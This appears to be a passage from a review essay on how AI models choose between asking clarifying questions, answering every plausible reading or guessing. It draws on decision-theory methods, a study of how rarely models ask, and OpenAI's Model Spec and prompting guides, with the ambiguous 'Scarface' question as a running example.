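Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, choose between asking and acting without training a model for it. They use an idea from decision theory, that a piece of information is worth as much as it improves the decision that follows:

value of a question = (expected reward after the reply) − (best expected reward without it)

The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts. To estimate the value, a language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then predicts how the user might reply to a closed question, such as a yes-or-no question, and revises the probabilities for each possible reply, while a program does the arithmetic.

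In this framework, the assistant ends a conversation by committing to one action. Dong and colleagues do not include a multi-answer among the actions they test, which makes clarifying questions look more valuable. For the Scarface question with a β of 0.7, an answer is worth 97.9 if the user says which film they mean, and the best guess without asking is worth 47.9, so asking is worth 50. If the assistant can also give a multi-answer worth 90.9, the value of asking falls to 7. A system that never considers a multi-answer would ask whenever α is below 50, although a multi-answer is better for any α above 7.

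The method accounts for how much is at stake. Dong and colleagues gave 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease, and their system kept asking questions for longer about the disease. Higher stakes weaken the case for guessing but don't necessarily favour asking over listing. If a correct Scarface answer were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, a clarifying question would be worth 500 points more than a guess but still only 7 more than a complete list. If the list omitted the intended reading 5% of the time and a clarifying question never missed it, asking would gain another 50 points over listing. When the stakes are high, the choice depends mainly on which approach is less likely to miss what the user meant.

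The calculation works only if the probabilities are good. Dong and colleagues compared it with simpler rules tuned for each cost, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model is confident enough. The table shows the average reward for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and disease tasks.

| Cost of each question | Best tuned rule | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
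| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

Without any tuning, the method did best when the penalty for asking was low. At the highest penalty, the best rule was never to ask, but the method kept asking and lost nearly a point. It must have overestimated how much its questions would help, and Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities for diseases were unreliable. Gemma made a similar mistake on AmbigQA, where it asked and listed far more than its answers justified. A calculation based on a model's confidence repeats the model's weaknesses, which training on the results of real attempts, as Berant and colleagues do, can correct for.

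### Choosing the prices

All of these methods need someone to decide how heavily to penalise a question or a word. Berant and colleagues supply α and β as numbers and leave inferring them from users' preferences or feedback to later work. That is difficult because the right values vary with the person and the situation, and small differences can change the best reply. In the Scarface case with a β of 0.7, an α of 6 favours asking and an α of 8 favours listing. Few users could say which α fits them, although the choice matters little so close to the threshold because the rewards differ by only a point.

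The ratio α/β may be easier to estimate, because estimating it doesn't require judging accuracy. A developer could show people a clarifying question and multi-answers of different lengths, and find the length at which they start to prefer the question. The CAmbigNQ preference test was similar, but it varied the number of readings instead of the length.

*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) replaces the penalty with a budget. It trains a coding assistant to write the best code it can while averaging no more than a set number of clarifying questions per conversation. The user simulator counts each question separately, so the assistant can't get around the limit by combining several in one message. A developer will probably find "one question per conversation" easier to choose than a value for α. But an average doesn't show which users would have preferred a list. The assistant can only ask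 or answer, so it would need a second budget for words before it could weigh a question against a multi-answer.

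## Deployed assistants: what they do and what developers tell them to do

A developer can describe in words when an assistant should guess, list readings or ask, instead of setting a numerical penalty. OpenAI does this in several published documents. They show what the company wants its models to do, but only tests can show how often the models do it.

### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 labelled ambiguous and 425 labelled clear. They also used the 2,460 disambiguated versions of the ambiguous questions. Six models were from OpenAI, two were Claude models from Anthropic, and two were small Qwen models from Alibaba. The Claude models are listed as version 3.5 in the text but as version 4.5 in one appendix table.

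Each model did two separate tasks. In the first, it responded to the question, either from memory or with passages from Wikipedia. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then recorded whether the reply contained a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer. In the second, the model judged whether the question was ambiguous and, if so, listed the possible interpretations. The table shows results without the passages for six of the ten models.

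| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
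| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4.1 labeled three quarters of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but it asked for clarification on only two. Across all ten models, between 86% and 99.5% of replies to ambiguous questions contained an answer, and refusals never exceeded 1.7%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones, so ambiguity doesn't seem to have prompted its requests.

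The passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from asking them on 2.3% of ambiguous questions to 0.3%, and GPT-4o stopped asking them. GPT-4o also called fewer questions of both kinds ambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a supporting passage as a sign that the question is answerable, instead of checking whether the passages support several readings. If so, an assistant that searches the web before replying may be less likely to ask.

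The models are worse at recognizing ambiguous questions than the table suggests, although the paper's title implies that they know which questions are ambiguous and don't show it. Most of them also classified many clear questions as ambiguous, and Qwen hardly distinguished the two kinds. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, about a third of its requests would have been about clear questions. It classified 52% of the disambiguated questions as ambiguous. AmbigQA's faulty labels probably explain some of these results, but such poor judgement is still some reason for a model not to act on it.

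Su and Cardie, much like Zhang and colleagues, blame training that rewards answers over expressions of doubt, but their experiment doesn't test this. They also told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged clarifying questions. In an appendix table, GPT-4.1's accuracy on ambiguous questions was 52.0% under a setting named "refuse_if_ambiguous" and 53.2% without it, so the model probably still answered most of them.

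### Multi-answers counted as direct answers

The judge had no separate category for replies that cover several readings. Its instructions, as worded, count "Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film, and Brian De Palma directed the 1983 remake" as a plain answer, just like "Brian De Palma" or a reply that states an assumption about which film the user meant. The results therefore show that the models rarely asked, but not how often they silently picked one reading.

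The judge did mark replies that "only answered", with no refusal or question, but those figures don't help. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the time, never refused and asked a question 0.3% of the time, so at least 99.2% of its replies should have this label. Only 91.7% do. The judge might have withheld the label from some replies that gave several answers, but the share is also about six points too low on clear questions, so labelling errors are a more likely explanation.

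In the study, GPT-4.1 answered 55.0% of the disambiguated questions correctly from memory, but it got every reading right for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions. Even if it had answered every reading, its full list would have been correct only about one time in five. A user who needed just one of those answers would have got a correct one more often than that, whether from a list or after a clarifying question.

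These models are also out of date. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, three months before the paper appeared. Newer models may well answer several readings at once more often, as Gemini 3 Flash did in the tests by Berant and colleagues. Su and Cardie's judge would have counted any such reply as a plain answer unless it also included a question.

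### What OpenAI wants in a live chat

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, roughly the trade-off that Berant and colleagues quantify. It should first look for the missing detail in the conversation, in files or on the web. If it is still unsure, it should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. OpenAI reasons that trivial questions waste the user's time and that an openly stated assumption is easy to correct.

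Two of the examples involve ambiguous names. When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" counts as a violation. However, when a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the assistant should either ask which of three teams they mean or give a comprehensive answer. It may guess the San Francisco Giants only if it has a reason, such as a record that the user is a fan.

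OpenAI doesn't explain why the two cases differ. Perhaps most people who ask about colleges in Rochester mean the one in New York, while the baseball and American football teams called the Giants both have many followers. That would fit the earlier finding that guessing works best when one reading dominates. A reply with three full rosters would also be very long, so asking is probably the more practical of the two permitted options.

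The Giants example allows an assistant to answer every plausible reading, but its approved replies are a clarifying question and a guess based on the user's history. The general list of ways to respond doesn't mention answering every reading either. It covers asking, stating assumptions, making informed guesses and suggesting how more information could improve the reply.

This seems to leave out the best option for short answers, which is to give both. In the style of the Rochester example, a reply about Scarface would be "Brian De Palma directed the 1983 film; let me know if you meant the 1932 one". That takes 16 words, and a user who meant the 1932 film still has to write back. The sentence that names both directors takes 14. Inviting a correction saves words only when the second answer is long, as a second list of colleges would be.

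The advice is also only a default. OpenAI gives it the lowest level of authority, so developers and users can override it, even implicitly. For example, if a developer asks for a code translation and wants only the code back, the assistant should not ask where the code will run. The approved reply states the assumption in a code comment.

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so the document is not evidence of what ChatGPT does. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well the models follow it. OpenAI has also updated the document since the version discussed here, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in its release notes don't mention clarifying questions, but they do mention other small changes, so the wording may now differ.

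### Different instructions for different tasks

OpenAI also publishes prompting guides with sample instructions that developers can copy into their products. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, from December 2025, recommends handling ambiguity differently for three kinds of task. For web research, the sample instructions tell the model not to ask clarifying questions and to "cover all plausible user intents". For questions where the model might give an overconfident answer, it should ask one to three clarifying questions or present two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. For interface design, the model should choose the simplest valid interpretation, because GPT-5.2 tends to write more code than the task needs.

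The other guides mostly favour choosing one reading. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes instructions for developers who want an *agent*, a system that carries out a task in many steps, to work with fewer interruptions. When unsure, the agent should find or work out the most reasonable approach and continue without asking for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has an example that tells customer-facing assistants to make reasonable assumptions and ask only when the missing information would "materially change the answer" or create real risk. The most recent guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, tells a model on a long task to state a reversible assumption and continue.

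| Task | Sample instructions for | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a risk of overconfident answers | GPT-5.2 | A few clarifying questions, or two or three labelled readings |
| Web research | GPT-5.2 | Every plausible reading, with no clarifying questions |
| Interface design | GPT-5.2 | The simplest valid reading |
| Autonomous agents | GPT-5 | The most reasonable reading, without asking |
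| Customer service and similar conversations | GPT-5.5 | A reasonable assumption, or a narrow question if the detail matters |
| Long tasks | GPT-6.2 | A stated assumption that the model can reverse |

These documents all come from one company, and the guides don't report how often models follow the sample instructions. Some of the instructions are also hard to apply. By definition, the missing detail in an ambiguous question changes the answer, so the GPT-5.5 rule, read literally, would require an assistant to ask for clarification about Scarface every time. But the same instructions favor progress over clarification when a request is "clear enough to attempt", which arguably means the assistant should answer without asking. A multi-answer would avoid the conflict because the user doesn't have to supply the detail.

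The GPT-5.5 guide also suggests starting ordinary factual questions with one broad search and answering from the results if they are good enough. That keeps replies quick but could leave out some readings, since In and colleagues found that such a search often misses some of the answers. The assistant can search again if the user asks for exhaustive coverage, but a user who doesn't know about the 1932 Scarface has no reason to ask.

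The same guide also warns developers against using words such as "always" and "never" for matters of judgement, including when to ask for clarification. The GPT-5.2 instructions for web research go against this later advice because they ban clarifying questions outright.

### Reports that take many minutes

Suppose a user asks a research agent for a report on how critics received Scarface, and the agent works for 20 minutes. If it picks the wrong film, every later search builds on the mistake, and the user may have to wait another 20 minutes for a new report. In a chat, the user can correct a wrong guess in a few seconds with a second message.

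A simple calculation shows how much the length of the task matters. Let *T* be the time the system takes to produce its answer, *r* the time the user takes to read and answer a clarifying question, and *p* the chance that the system's guess is right. If a user who gets the wrong reading notices it at once and needs the same time *r* to correct it, the expected delays are:

asking first: *r*

guessing: (1 − *p*) × (*r* + *T*)

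Asking is quicker when

*T* > *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If the user takes 10 seconds to answer a clarifying question and the system guesses right 90% of the time, asking saves time on any task longer than 90 seconds. Guessing adds an average of 1.5 seconds to a 5-second chat reply and about two minutes to the 20-minute report, while asking adds 10 seconds to either. Guessing becomes quicker for the report only if the system is right more than 99% of the time.

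This assumes that the user is there to reply. If they request the report and leave for an hour, they may come back to a clarifying question and still have to wait the full 20 minutes. If the agent guesses, they have to wait only if it guessed wrong. If it covers both films and finishes within the hour, they don't have to wait.

An unattended report is therefore one of the best places to cover every plausible reading, which may be why the GPT-5.2 guide recommends doing so for research. The guide gives little reason beyond the aim of breadth and depth when the request is uncertain. A ban on questions also makes sense when another program requests the report and nobody is there to answer. It is harder to justify when a person has just typed the request and could reply before the work starts.

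Covering every reading still takes more work. The two Scarface reports could share some research, because reviews of the remake may compare it with the original, but unrelated readings need separate searches. If the agent has a fixed amount of time, it can give each of four readings only a quarter of it. The instruction to provide both breadth and depth is realistic only if the agent can work longer or run several searches in parallel.

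The GPT-6.2 guide describes a way to reduce these drawbacks. A developer can give the model a tool for asking the user a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, a research agent could ask which Scarface the user means and start with sources that discuss both films. If the user replies, it can drop the other film, and if they have left, it can cover both. The guide's sample instructions, however, tell the model to state an assumption rather than report on every reading.

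Showing a plan at the start can also prevent a wasted run. According to the release notes, GPT-5.4 Thinking can do this in ChatGPT so that users can redirect it while it works. If the plan includes reviews from 1983, a user who wants the 1932 film can correct it within the first minute, and everyone else can ignore the plan. This helps only if the user is watching and the plan includes the detail that distinguishes the readings.

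The guide also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's largest model in that family, may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. This seems quite different from the models Su and Cardie tested, which almost never asked. But the guide doesn't report how often this happens, and a model may behave differently on long tasks than on short factual questions. This tendency explains why many of the sample instructions encourage the model to keep going.

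### Tasks with side effects

OpenAI is stricter about actions that are hard to undo. The GPT-6.2 guide allows the model to interrupt a long task only when it is blocked, the scope changes significantly, the user has a decision to make, or the next step is irreversible or destructive. The *Model Spec* gives its rule on limiting side effects the highest level of authority, so developers and users cannot override it. A developer can therefore forbid an assistant from asking which Scarface a user means, but can't permit it to delete files carelessly.

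A wrong guess can do lasting damage. The *Model Spec* mentions an assistant that deletes every file when asked to clean up a user's desktop, and a text that goes to an ex instead of a spouse.

Users who have to confirm every step, including trivial ones, may start to approve everything automatically. OpenAI therefore prefers to settle the main details together. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant lists its assumptions before booking anything, including non-stop flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a budget of $4,000. The user can correct any of them in a single reply.

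Sometimes one action is acceptable under several readings. Another user in the *Model Spec* asks the assistant to clean up their email by deleting old promotions and unsubscribing from newsletters they don't read. In the approved reply, the assistant suggests archiving the promotions, so the user can recover any they wanted, and listing the newsletters before unsubscribing. Archiving clears the inbox whether the user wanted the promotions deleted permanently or just out of the way. Unsubscribing is harder to reverse, and "newsletters I don't read" could include one the user is saving for later, so the assistant has to check first.
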